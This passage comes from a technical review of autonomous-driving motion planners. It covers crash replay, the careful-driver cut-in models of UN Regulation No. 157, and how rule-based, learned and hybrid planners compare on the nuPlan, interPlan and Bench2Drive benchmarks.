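
The chosen trajectory left a gap of 0.6 m, but the recorded positions show the car swinging from side to side around the trajectory, further each time, until it hits the obstacle. The investigator therefore checks the tracking controller. Its gains are K_p = 0.1 and K_d = 0.2, as in the earlier steering example, and the simulated steering responds 0.1 s late. In theory, this loop becomes unstable at 20 m/s if the delay exceeds 0.054 s, so a growing oscillation is expected. Dividing both gains by four would raise this limit to 0.21 s, the same as at 10 m/s.

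The investigator can then test this explanation by rerunning the scenario. Because the planner is deterministic, the first rerun reproduces the crash. The investigator then changes only the two gains and runs the scenario again. If the car now passes safely, the gains were a cause of the crash. This second run needs a simulator that recalculates the sensor inputs, because the car no longer follows the recorded motion. The investigator also has to control timing, because a planner that stops searching at a deadline may evaluate fewer candidates on a slower computer and choose a different trajectory.

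Neural networks can be repeatable too, if their weights and random numbers stay fixed. But unlike a Frenet planner, a network that outputs waypoints gives no list of rejected alternatives or breakdown of costs. After a replay, the investigator still has to change the network's inputs and infer what mattered from how its output changes.

Even a readable record can be too long for a person to read in full. A planner that evaluates 150 candidate trajectories ten times a second produces 90,000 cost lists per minute, so investigators need software to search them. The lists also show only why one candidate beat another under the given weights, not whether those weights were sensible.

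### How a driver model becomes a legal standard

An investigator may also have to decide whether anyone could have avoided the crash. Regulators can answer this with a simulated careful driver like the one in the first section. A collision that this driver avoids counts as preventable.

UN Regulation No. 157 takes this approach for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways at up to 130 km/h and hand control back to the driver when necessary. The regulation prohibits these systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

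The regulation has a binding formula for cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. An annex adds two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance. The formula and both models assume that the driver only brakes and never swerves:

| | Binding formula | Driver model 1 | Driver model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction begins when | The other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking | Its centre is more than 0.375 m from its lane centre and a collision is less than 2 s away | It moves towards the lane and the gap is too short |
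| Delay before braking | 0.35 s | 0.4 s to recognise the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 6 m/s² immediately | 7.59 m/s², reached over 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |

The values for model 1 apply on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 1. Model 1 brakes slightly harder, at 0.85 g, once the other car is fully in front. Braking builds up at 12.65 m/s³ in both models.

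The binding formula uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, v_rel. The system has to avoid the collision if, when the tyre reaches the 0.3 m line,

TTC > v_rel/(2·6) + 0.35

The formula follows from the values in the table. During the delay, the gap shrinks by 0.35·v_rel. It shrinks by a further v_rel²/(2·6) while braking at 6 m/s² removes the speed difference. Dividing the sum by v_rel gives the right-hand side. The formula also requires the other car to hold its speed and its sideways movement to have been visible for at least 0.72 s.

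### A worked cut-in

Suppose an automated car is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A car in the next lane is driving at 15 m/s and starts to move over at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Its tyre has to travel 1.1 m to reach the 0.3 m line. When it gets there, the gap between the two cars is 12.5 m.

Under the binding formula, the automated car has to avoid the collision, because the time to collision (12.5/10 = 1.25 s) is above the threshold (10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s) and the movement has been visible for 1.1 s. The car needs 11.8 m and has 12.5 m.

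**Driver model 1.** The other car's centre passes the 0.375 m threshold 0.725 s before the tyre reaches the line. The gap is then 19.75 m, so a collision is just under 2 s away and the driver begins to react. Braking starts 1.15 s later, when 8.25 m are left. The gap shrinks by another 5.5 m while the braking builds up. The car is then still closing at 7.7 m/s and needs 3.9 m to match the other car's speed, but only 2.7 m remain. The cars collide with a speed difference of about 4 m/s, so the collision was unpreventable under this model.

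*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes model 1 with an additional deceleration of 0.4 m/s² when the driver's foot leaves the accelerator. This deceleration does not change the result.

In **driver model 2**, the reaction begins as soon as the other car starts to move sideways, when the gap is 23.5 m. After 0.75 s, 16 m are left. Even with braking limited to 4 m/s², the driver needs only 14.1 m to match the other car's speed, so the collision was preventable.

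The two careful-driver models thus give different results for the same event, mainly because model 2 starts braking almost 0.8 s earlier. Approval depends on the binding formula, which an automated car that crashed here would have failed to meet. UNECE also expects automated systems to avoid some collisions that the driver models would not.

If the other car had moved sideways at 2 m/s, its movement would have been visible for only 0.55 s before the tyre reached the line, so the binding formula would not have applied. The general ban on preventable collisions still would have.

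These calculations show why regulators might prefer a crude driver model to a realistic one. With a crude model, a manufacturer can calculate in advance what its system has to achieve, and an accident investigator can repeat the calculation years later. A neural network trained on human driving might predict real drivers better, but retraining it could unintentionally change which accidents legally count as preventable.

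### Do the models drive like careful people?

A readable standard can still be wrong about human drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tests both benchmark models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded everyday driving. In each, a human driver avoided a crash after another vehicle cut in. The researchers replaced the driver's reaction with each model's. One model generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three cases. The other generally braked much earlier than the humans.

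The three crashes are a serious problem for the first model because it would have classed them as unpreventable, although an ordinary driver had prevented each one. Early braking makes the standard stricter, perhaps too strict for a competent human to meet. The sample contained only events that ended well, so it cannot show how often the models would avoid crashes that real drivers failed to avoid.

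Real drivers also differ from one another, which a single reaction time doesn't capture. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead estimates the probability that a skilled and attentive driver would crash, and classifies a collision as preventable if that probability is below 50%. The human driver model crashed in 24 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, 9 of 10,000 simulations of a braking car ahead, and none of 10,000 simulated approaches to a slower vehicle.

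With this method, every cut-in with a gap of more than 20 m is preventable at 10 m/s, but many are not at 50 m/s. The 50% threshold is a value judgement. A crash counts as preventable even if four in ten careful drivers would have had it. With a threshold of 10%, many more situations would count as unpreventable for the automated car.

### The newer UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

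The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation No. 157 does. According to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website on vehicle regulations, the rules depend more on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

Manufacturers may also get more freedom to define the careful driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them use a reference driver model, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, and would not rank these options. They would have to explain their choice and account for national differences. The choice could change the conclusion in the worked cut-in, where a manufacturer using model 1 could call the collision unpreventable but one using model 2 could not.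 Assessors will therefore need to see the assumptions behind each manufacturer's comparison.

UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for the draft regulation, which would be No. 185. The notice, dated 30 July 2026, starts a six-month objection period. The regulation takes effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

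### Reference planners in research

Researchers also use simple planners as reference points. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* uses FRENETIX to drive the simulated cars, not as the system under test. A test author describes a scenario only by its main stages. For an overtake, one car is first behind another, then in the lane to its left, then ahead of it in the same lane. A logic solver turns this description into waypoints for FRENETIX to follow. A monitor then discards runs whose recorded motion does not match the description.

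FRENETIX shows whether a car could physically drive the solver's rough plan, which moves cars between the cells of a grid. In the first experiment, RoadLogic generated ten simulations from each of seven descriptions, and all 70 matched their descriptions. When the researchers randomly sampled starting distances and other values to get more variety, some simulations no longer matched and others timed out. The results are evidence that FRENETIX is useful for producing tests, but they provide little evidence about its safety because the cars only had to complete simple scenarios with a few vehicles.

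NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, uses a rule-based planner to measure progress. Each test starts from a recorded scene. The planner under test proposes a trajectory, and the benchmark simulates the next 4 s while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The original score is

score = N·D·(5·P + 5·M + 2·C)/12

N is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and D is 0 if it leaves the driveable area. Otherwise both are normally 1. M measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. P, which is capped at 1, is the car's progress along the route divided by the safe progress of PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner whose internal scoring resembles nuPlan's.

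The score divides a planner's progress by PDM-Closed's because a fixed target distance would be unfair. Driving 10 m in 4 s is poor progress on an empty road but may be excellent in a traffic jam. The division also makes every score depend on how well PDM-Closed drives. If a learned planner covers 30 m safely and comfortably in a scene where PDM-Closed covers 40 m, P is 0.75 and the learned planner scores 0.90. If PDM-Closed is too cautious and covers only 30 m, the same drive scores 1.

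### When a weak baseline flatters its rival

A weak baseline can make a new method look good. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, by Wang, Jia and colleagues, compares six methods at a simulated junction in CARLA where a parked truck hides pedestrians. The pedestrians step out at random times and cross at 1 m/s. One of the methods, a PID controller, holds a fixed speed until a pedestrian becomes visible, and then an emergency rule applies the brakes. It cannot slow down for a pedestrian who might be behind the truck.

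The researchers' own method estimates the probability of a collision from the car's position and speed, and slows the car when the risk is too high. They tested five combinations of starting distance and speed, with 50 runs each. The table gives averages over the five, with the range in brackets:

| Method | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| New risk-based method | 99% (98–100%) | 21.6 s (11–27 s) |
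| Fixed braking whenever there is any hidden risk | 99% (98–100%) | 37.7 s (23–55 s) |
| Always stopping at the junction | 96% (94–98%) | 29.9 s (25–35 s) |
| Predictive control that assumes a hidden pedestrian | 89% (82–94%) | 33.6 s (28–42 s) |
| PID at a fixed speed | 80% (66–100%) | 17.7 s (9–33 s) |
| TransFuser, a learned end-to-end model | 63% (52–80%) | 22.6 s (8–34 s) |

PID was the fastest method on average and the second least safe. Its results varied widely between settings. Wang and colleagues do not list the speeds that PID had to hold, but dividing the starting distance by the travel time gives a rough estimate. PID averaged about 5.5 m/s in the one setting where it had no collisions, and 13 to 14 m/s in two settings where only 70% and 74% of runs were safe. Speed was not the only factor, since the setting with the lowest share of safe runs, 66%, averaged about 6.5 m/s. Still,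 much of the result probably reflects the choice of target speed rather than PID control itself.

In the setting where PID had no collisions, the new method collided once in 50 runs and took 27 s instead of 33 s. One collision is too few to show a difference in safety, so the new method's clear advantage there was speed.

The new method also had an advantage over PID because it calculated risk from simulations that used the same distribution of pedestrian arrival times as the tests, while PID had no information about hidden pedestrians. TransFuser was at a disadvantage because the researchers used the published model without retraining it for this junction, and it slowed down for trees and street lights. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what a learned planner could achieve with suitable training.

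The table contains a better simple baseline, which is to always stop at the junction. This rule is as readable as holding a fixed speed, and it was safe in 96% of runs. Compared with it, the new method mainly saves about 8 s and is perhaps slightly safer. This comparison is more informative than the one with PID, which makes the benefit look much larger.

### Readable code can still be wrong

A person can read every line of a program and still miss what the lines do together. For example, Apollo's code was public when Kim and colleagues found 15 causes of hazardous behaviour in it. To verify a planner, engineers have to state what it must never do, then prove or test that it never does it. Readable code makes verification easier but does not replace it.

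The description of what should happen can also be wrong. In one RoadLogic simulation, the car behind moved into the left lane and drove ahead, and the other car then moved into the left lane behind it. This matched every stage of the overtake description, but it was not what the test's author meant by overtaking. The researchers then required the other car to be in a particular lane at the start and at the end. As written, this condition would still allow that car to change lanes in between if it came back.

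Cost functions can have the same problem. Suppose a planner wants to drive at 7 m/s and pays 0.2 times the squared difference from that speed. To make it careful around pedestrians, an engineer adds a penalty of 3 for every second that the car is within 1.5 m of one. The car has to pass a person standing at the roadside and will be that close for 10 m:

| Passing speed | Speed cost | Closeness cost | Total | Total with a doubled penalty |
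|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.80 | 12.80 |
| 6 m/s | 0.20 | 5.00 | 5.20 | 10.20 |
| 7 m/s | 0.00 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 8.57 |
| 8 m/s | 0.20 | 3.75 | **3.95** | 7.70 |
| 9 m/s | 0.80 | 3.33 | 4.13 | **7.47** |
| 10 m/s | 1.80 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 7.80 |

Without the penalty, the car would pass the pedestrian at 7 m/s. With it, the car speeds up to 8 m/s, because a faster pass means less time near the pedestrian. If the engineer notices that the car is not careful enough and doubles the penalty, the car passes at 9 m/s. Both terms are easy to understand, but their sum produces the opposite of what the engineer wanted.

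The usual reply is that such a mistake is easy to find once somebody looks for it. An engineer can see in the cost list that the closeness cost falls as speed rises, and can replace the penalty with one that grows with speed. This is a good argument that readability helps with repair, but it is less convincing as an argument for safety, because somebody first has to notice the behaviour, and in a planner with dozens of cost terms it may appear only in rare situations.

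### What a fair baseline needs

In a fair comparison, both planners get the same inputs. If only one has privileged perception, the result reflects differences in both perception and planning. The same applies to forecasts, maps and knowledge of the test itself, such as the pedestrian arrival times in the hidden-pedestrian study. If a test is meant to show the value of extra information, the researchers should also test the simple planner with that information, for example by giving the PID controller a lower target speed wherever a truck blocks the view.

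The baseline also needs tuning, on different scenarios from those in the final test. Without tuning, it may fail for reasons an engineer could quickly fix, as many of FRENETIX's collisions in the CommonRoad scenarios suggest. Tuning it on the test scenarios makes it look better than it would be elsewhere. At the hidden-pedestrian junction, the researchers could have used one set of simulated runs to find the highest PID speed that was safe 95% of the time, and then compared the methods on new runs. The new method should be tuned in the same way, with similar effort.

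Finally, the researchers should disclose the tracking controller, including its gains, speed limits, update rate and any rule that can override the plan. UniAD's score in Bench2Drive depended heavily on one such rule, so readers need to know the controller as well as the planner to interpret the score. If both planners can work with the same controller, sharing it simplifies the comparison. If one needs a different controller, as a Frenet planner might, testing each planner with each controller shows how much of the difference in results comes from planning.

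## How do classical and learned planners compare when perception is perfect?

Benchmarks such as nuPlan leave out perception and give every planner the same labelled objects and detailed map. On nuPlan in 2023, rule-based planners clearly beat learned ones. By 2026, a learned planner had overtaken them in ordinary traffic, but a rule-based planner still scored far higher than the learned planners in tests with blocked lanes and accidents. Planners that combine the two approaches scored highest on both kinds of test.

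### The nuPlan benchmark

Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They left out drives in heavy rain or at night, which would have made the object labels less accurate. The inputs still contain some errors, though all planners get the same ones. Software inferred each traffic light's state from the movement of traffic, and in a check of about 1,000 frames it was right for only 69% of the visible lights.

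Each test scenario is a 15-second simulation that starts from a recorded scene. The planner proposes a trajectory, an LQR tracking controller follows it, and a bicycle model calculates the car's movement. There are two traffic modes:

- In replayed traffic, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the tested car does.
- In reactive traffic, other vehicles follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle in front, which may be the tested car. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

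The score for a scenario multiplies four penalties by a weighted average:

score = N·D·W·G·(5·M + 5·P + 4·V + 2·C)/16

As in the NAVSIM score, N covers collisions, D covers leaving the driveable area, M covers time to collision and C covers comfort. W falls to 0.5 or 0 if the car drives against the traffic, and G is 0 if it makes too little progress. P measures progress compared with the human driver, and V compliance with the speed limit. Each term is at most 1.

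A car that covers only 80% of the human driver's distance but otherwise drives perfectly scores 0.94, usually reported as 94 out of 100. An at-fault collision with another vehicle reduces the score to 0, even if the car covers the full distance. A planner's result is its average score over all scenarios, so a low result can come from collisions in a few scenarios or slow driving in all of them.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

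The vehicles in reactive traffic choose their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which traffic researchers published in 2000. It sets the acceleration from the car's speed v and the gap s to the vehicle in front:

dv/dt = a·(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the target speed, s\* the desired gap and δ an exponent, often 4. The second term reduces the acceleration as the car approaches its target speed, and the third makes it brake when the gap is too small. In the original model, the desired gap depends on the speed and on how fast the car is closing in:

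s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv/(2·√(a·b))

s₀ is the gap at standstill, T the time gap, Δv the closing speed and b a comfortable braking rate.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, a = 1 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. On an empty road it accelerates at 0.80 m/s². If it is 40 m behind another car that is also driving at 10 m/s, the desired gap is 17 m and the acceleration drops to 0.62 m/s². If the other car holds its speed, the gap settles at 19 m.

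IDM controls only speed, so nuPlan's IDM planner also searches the map for lanes that lead to the destination and follows their centre lines.

### PDM-Closed

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that no single target speed suited IDM in every scenario. The car drove either too aggressively or too slowly. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, therefore tries several:

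1. Find a sequence of lanes to the destination and use their centre line as the reference line.
2. Forecast the other road users for 8 s, assuming that they keep their speed and direction.
3. Generate 15 proposals, each 4 s long, by combining five IDM target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) with three offsets (1 m left, 0 m and 1 m right).
4. Simulate each proposal with the same controller and vehicle model as the benchmark, to find out how the car would really move.
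5. Score each simulated movement for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, using a formula close to nuPlan's.
6. Choose the proposal with the highest score and extend it to 8 s. If it leads to a collision within 2 s, brake instead.

The emergency brake works only when the car is driving slower than 5 m/s, according to *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

PDM-Closed resembles a Frenet planner, since both combine sideways offsets with speeds and choose the best resulting trajectory. The main difference is that PDM-Closed sets speed with IDM, whereas a Frenet planner uses polynomials.

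PDM-Closed scored 92 in reactive traffic. Its score dropped to 89 without the extra offsets, 88 without the extra speeds, and 86 without the forecasts.

### The 2023 result

Dauner and colleagues compared planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types. They also gave each planner an open-loop score, which measures how closely its 8-second plan matches the human driver's movement:

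| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |

The two rule-based planners have the highest closed-loop scores and the lowest open-loop scores. Among the learned planners, PlanCNN scores highest in closed loop and lowest in open loop.

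The reversal occurs partly because the open-loop score rewards imitating the human driver, even in arbitrary choices. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, so it got a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop one. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop its small errors built up until the car left the road.

PDM-Open also shows how little the open-loop score measures. This small neural network had the best open-loop score in the comparison, even though it receives only the centre line and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users.

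The other reason is that nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 s of each trajectory, while the open-loop score covers all 8 s. Dauner and colleagues showed this with PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's plan. When they corrected only the part after 2 s, the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84 and the car drove exactly as before. When they corrected the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

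An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The ranking averaged the open-loop score and both closed-loop scores, so the learned part helped it win by raising its open-loop score, although it did not improve its driving.

### Did the benchmark favour PDM-Closed?

PDM-Closed scores its candidate trajectories with nearly the same formula that the benchmark uses to score planners, which probably explains much of its lead over IDM. This similarity does not explain why IDM, which has no such scoring step, also beat every learned planner in the table.

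Unlike most learned planners, PDM-Closed also simulates nuPlan's controller before choosing a plan, so it can allow for the controller's errors. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan et al., 2026) replaced the controller with a more accurate one, and the reactive score of its learned planner, LAD, rose from 78.4 to 82.5.

Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that reactive traffic may give IDM-based planners a further advantage, because the other vehicles also follow IDM. PDM-Closed scores almost the same in replayed and reactive traffic, so it does not need IDM traffic to do well. But FlowDrive, a learned planner from 2025, trails it by 1.6 points in replayed traffic and by 6.8 in reactive traffic, according to Le Large and colleagues, which suggests that the type of traffic affects PDM-Closed's lead. The gap may be larger in reactive traffic because FlowDrive learned from recordings of human drivers,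 who do not behave like IDM.

Neither mode is realistic, because replayed vehicles cannot react, and IDM vehicles are unusually passive and never leave the centre of their lane.

The most important objection is that PDM-Closed scores above 90 even though it cannot change lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examines the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty of the low scores resulted from simulation faults, such as the car starting off the road or an object suddenly appearing in front of it. In eight scenarios, the IDM traffic did something dangerous, such as running a red light. Thirteen were basic mistakes by the planner, six were collisions with pedestrians and four were collisions during merges. None of the 51 required the car to negotiate a lane change with other traffic.

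Val14 therefore supports only the conclusion that simple rules are enough for most ordinary driving along a known lane when the map and object positions are accurate.

### Construction zones, accidents and jaywalkers

Hallgarten and colleagues built a harder benchmark, interPlan, by adding obstacles, road users and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has eight types of scenario, with ten scenarios of each. Pedestrians step out when the car approaches, so the planner always has a chance to react. In the lane-change scenarios, some drivers brake as soon as the car enters their lane, while others react only when it has merged completely.

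The score is nuPlan's with two main changes. It also includes the share of required lane changes that the car completes, and it is zero if the car gets stuck behind an obstacle.

The table shows three rule-based planners and DTPP, which tied for the best result among the learned ones. MOBIL is a set of rules that decides when a lane change is safe:

| Scenario type | IDM | IDM with MOBIL | PDM-Closed | DTPP (learned) |
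|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 0 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 66 | 66 | 48 | 44 |
| Parked vehicle, room to squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 74 | 10 |
| Parked vehicle, oncoming lane needed | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 61 | 71 | 62 | 40 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61 | 21 | 62 | 36 |
| Lane change, dense traffic | 61 | 70 | 62 | 34 |
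| All | 31 | 31 | 42 | 25 |

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42, and even 42 overstates its performance. More than half of its points came from the lane-change scenarios, where it never reached the required lane but scored 62 for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. IDM with MOBIL reached the required lane in 52% of these scenarios but avoided collisions in only 80% of them.

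PDM-Closed did well at squeezing past parked vehicles because its 1 m offsets were often enough. It did worse than plain IDM with jaywalkers because it checks its speed choices for collisions only 2 s ahead. In two scenarios, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. In another, the car swerved around the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped.

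The learned planners did not generalise better, although better generalisation is a common argument for using them. The weakest ones, Urban Driver and GC-PGP, predict waypoints directly. DTPP generates candidate trajectories and rates them with a learned cost function, so it is structurally closer to a Frenet planner. All of them had trained only on ordinary nuPlan scenarios, which contain few or no examples of such situations.

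Hallgarten and colleagues also let a language model choose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or merging left, once a second, while PDM-Closed planned the movement. The best version scored 53. It often switched between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck.

### The ranking in 2026

The next table shows the highest scores in the 2026 comparisons by Le Large and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues. Each row uses one set of scenarios and one traffic mode:

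| Test | Best rule-based | Best learned | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed | PDM-Closed, 92.8 | FlowDrive, 91.2 | Mosaic, 95.6 |
| Val14, reactive | RAD, 92.3 | GIGAFLOW, 93.8 | Mosaic, 94.2 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | RAD, 80.5 | LAD, 70.8 | Two planners, 82.0 |
| interPlan, reactive | RAD, 72 | LAD, 40 | RAD-LAD, 74 |

Hybrid planners score highest in every row. On Val14, learned planners have nearly caught up with rule-based ones in replayed traffic and have overtaken them in reactive traffic. On the two harder tests, rule-based planners lead learned ones by 10 and 32 points.

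FlowDrive and the similar Diffusion Planner learn to turn random noise into human-like trajectories in several steps. On Val14 with reactive traffic, FlowDrive scores 85.4 and Diffusion Planner 82.4, well above the best learned planner of 2023 but below PDM-Closed. Both reach about 93 when hand-written rules refine or select their trajectories.

GIGAFLOW, from 2025, was trained through self-play reinforcement learning, in which copies of the same network drive among each other in simulation and learn from rewards. It never used nuPlan's recordings. Its score of 93.8 is the clearest evidence that learned planners can drive well in closed loop without hand-written rules. It probably does well because its training exposed it to the consequences of its own mistakes, which imitating recordings alone does not do. The model is closed-source, and Le Large and colleagues list no score for it in replayed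 traffic or on interPlan, so it is unclear how it would handle an accident site.

CaRL, another 2025 planner trained by reinforcement learning, outputs control commands instead of a trajectory, which avoids the mismatch between a planner and nuPlan's controller. Ghosh and colleagues treat CaRL as a separate line of research and leave it out of their rankings.

RAD shows how much of PDM-Closed's poor result on interPlan came from missing features. Ghosh and colleagues made these changes to PDM-Closed:

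- It searches for a route again at every step. PDM-Closed does this only once, at the start, and cannot recover if that route turns out to be blocked.
- It also generates proposals along neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones.
- It adds a set of typical manoeuvres taken from recorded human driving.
- Its score rewards getting closer to the destination.
- When the road is blocked, it reduces the penalties for leaving the driveable area or driving against the traffic.

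These changes raised the interPlan score from 42 to 72 without a neural network. Adding LAD, which is built on a small language model, raised it only to 74. On Val14, RAD performs about as well as PDM-Closed, so the changes did not noticeably harm ordinary driving.

RAD's lead on the harder tests should be interpreted with some caution. Its designers knew where PDM-Closed failed on interPlan and added rules for those situations, while the learned planners had no comparable training. They also describe Test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult scenarios, as a selection of cases in which PDM-Closed does badly. A planner with different weaknesses would have an advantage over PDM-Closed on this set even if it were no better overall. RAD's result shows that engineers can write rules for known problems, but not how RAD would handle unforeseen ones.

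Some published scores are not comparable. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves a learned planner by letting it drive, finding its mistakes and training it on better alternatives, all on the same benchmark scenarios later used to score it. This is a reasonable test of whether a planner can correct its mistakes, but the scores should not be ranked against those of planners that had never encountered the scenarios.

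Val14 has also become too easy to separate the best planners. Mosaic, which chooses between the plans of PDM-Closed and a hybrid version of FlowDrive, leads GIGAFLOW by 0.4 points. Changing the scores of four scenarios from 0 to 100 would produce the same difference. Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 collisions that Mosaic caused in the 1,118 reactive scenarios and found that no planner could have avoided ten of them, because the car started in an impossible position or the recorded objects were faulty.

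InterPlan leaves much more room for improvement, with Mosaic scoring 54 overall and only 18 in construction zones. But the benchmark has 80 scenarios, so a single one can change the total by more than a point, and the 2-point difference between RAD and RAD-LAD is weak evidence that the language model helps.

### Exact inputs and cameras in the same test

Researchers usually test planners with exact inputs on nuPlan and end-to-end models on other benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell how much perception errors matter. *Bench2Drive-Plan* tested five planners that receive exact inputs and twelve end-to-end models on the same 220 simulated routes, with the same controller and scoring. All 17 are learned, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about rule-based planners.

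PLUTO, the best of the five planners given exact inputs, scored 64.7 and successfully completed 36% of the routes. Two end-to-end models that rely on cameras, HiP-AD and SimLingo, did better, scoring 86.8 and 85.1 and completing more than two thirds. The other ten scored between 39 and 65.

These models differ in many ways besides their inputs, so the researchers also swapped the inputs of two planners with similar designs. They connected PLUTO to VAD's camera-based perception and gave VAD's planner exact inputs:

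| Planner | Exact inputs | Camera-based perception |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| VAD | 48.8 | 44.3 |

Exact inputs added only 3 to 5 points, whereas PLUTO's planner scored 16 to 17 points more than VAD's with either kind of input. Even the small gain from exact inputs is uncertain, because VAD scored 38.7 in the main comparison and 44.3 when re-evaluated for this experiment, and that 5.6-point difference is larger than the gain.

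Details of the planner and its training mattered much more. VAD's score rose from 44.3 to 56.4 when the researchers made it predict positions instead of steps between positions, gave planning errors more weight in training and ignored uncertain detections. Diffusion Planner's score rose from 37.8 to 58.8 when they cropped the lanes in its map input to the car's surroundings. The planner represents each lane by a fixed number of points, and Bench2Drive has many more long lanes than nuPlan, so without cropping, the points near the car were too far apart.

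The low scores of planners developed for nuPlan may therefore partly reflect how well the researchers adapted them to a new simulator. The swap experiment also left out HiP-AD and SimLingo, so it cannot explain why those two are so far ahead.

Perception errors likewise had a small effect in an experiment on nuPlan. Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the size, position and heading of detected objects, and Urban Driver's reactive score fell only from 67 to 64. But the planner still received every object, so the experiment did not test what happens when the perception system misses a pedestrian entirely. An average over ordinary scenarios would also be a poor measure of that risk.

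## What happens when a textbook planner replaces a learned one on the same perception?

A planner on the road, unlike one on nuPlan, must rely solely on the output of the car's own perception system. In November 2026, Look tested whether classical planners still drive well on such output. It replaced the learned planner in the end-to-end model UniAD with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The Frenet planners among them raised it much less.

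### An earlier test with a braking rule

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, had already tried a much simpler substitute. They edited recorded drives so that another car was on a collision course, with about 4 s until impact, and rendered the camera images that UniAD would receive. Their rule holds a constant speed until UniAD detects an object less than 2 s ahead and within 2 m to either side, then brakes. A run scores 5 points if the car avoids a collision and between 0 and 4 if it crashes, depending on how much it reduced the impact speed.

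| | Mean score | Crashes with standing car | Crashes with oncoming car | Crashes with crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD, network only | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with its final optimisation step | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |

The rule did well against stationary cars, but in other cases it only reduced the impact speed. Its overall collision rate (69.9%) was about the same as the complete UniAD's (68.7%). With VAD's perception, the rule scored slightly lower than VAD with a similar optimisation step.

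Ljungbergh and colleagues also checked whether UniAD had detected the other car. It detected stationary cars 5 to 25 m away at least 97% of the time, so missed detections cannot explain most of those crashes.

### The swap inside UniAD

UniAD won the best-paper award at CVPR 2023, a leading computer vision conference. Its modules pass information to one another and to the planner as learned vectors. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), UniAD's developers had validated it only in open loop.

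The modules also produce readable outputs, which Look's textbook planners used. Look froze UniAD's weights and ran the whole network on every frame. The only difference was whether the same controller received UniAD's own waypoints or those of a textbook planner. UniAD's planner kept its optimisation step and had access to the learned vectors, so it had more information than the textbook planners.

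Without a map, the software constructs a reference line. It draws a fan of curves ahead of the car, keeps those that follow the navigation command, and picks the one that stays longest on UniAD's predicted road area. The goal is a point on this line just beyond what the car can reach in 3 s, and at most 50 m away.

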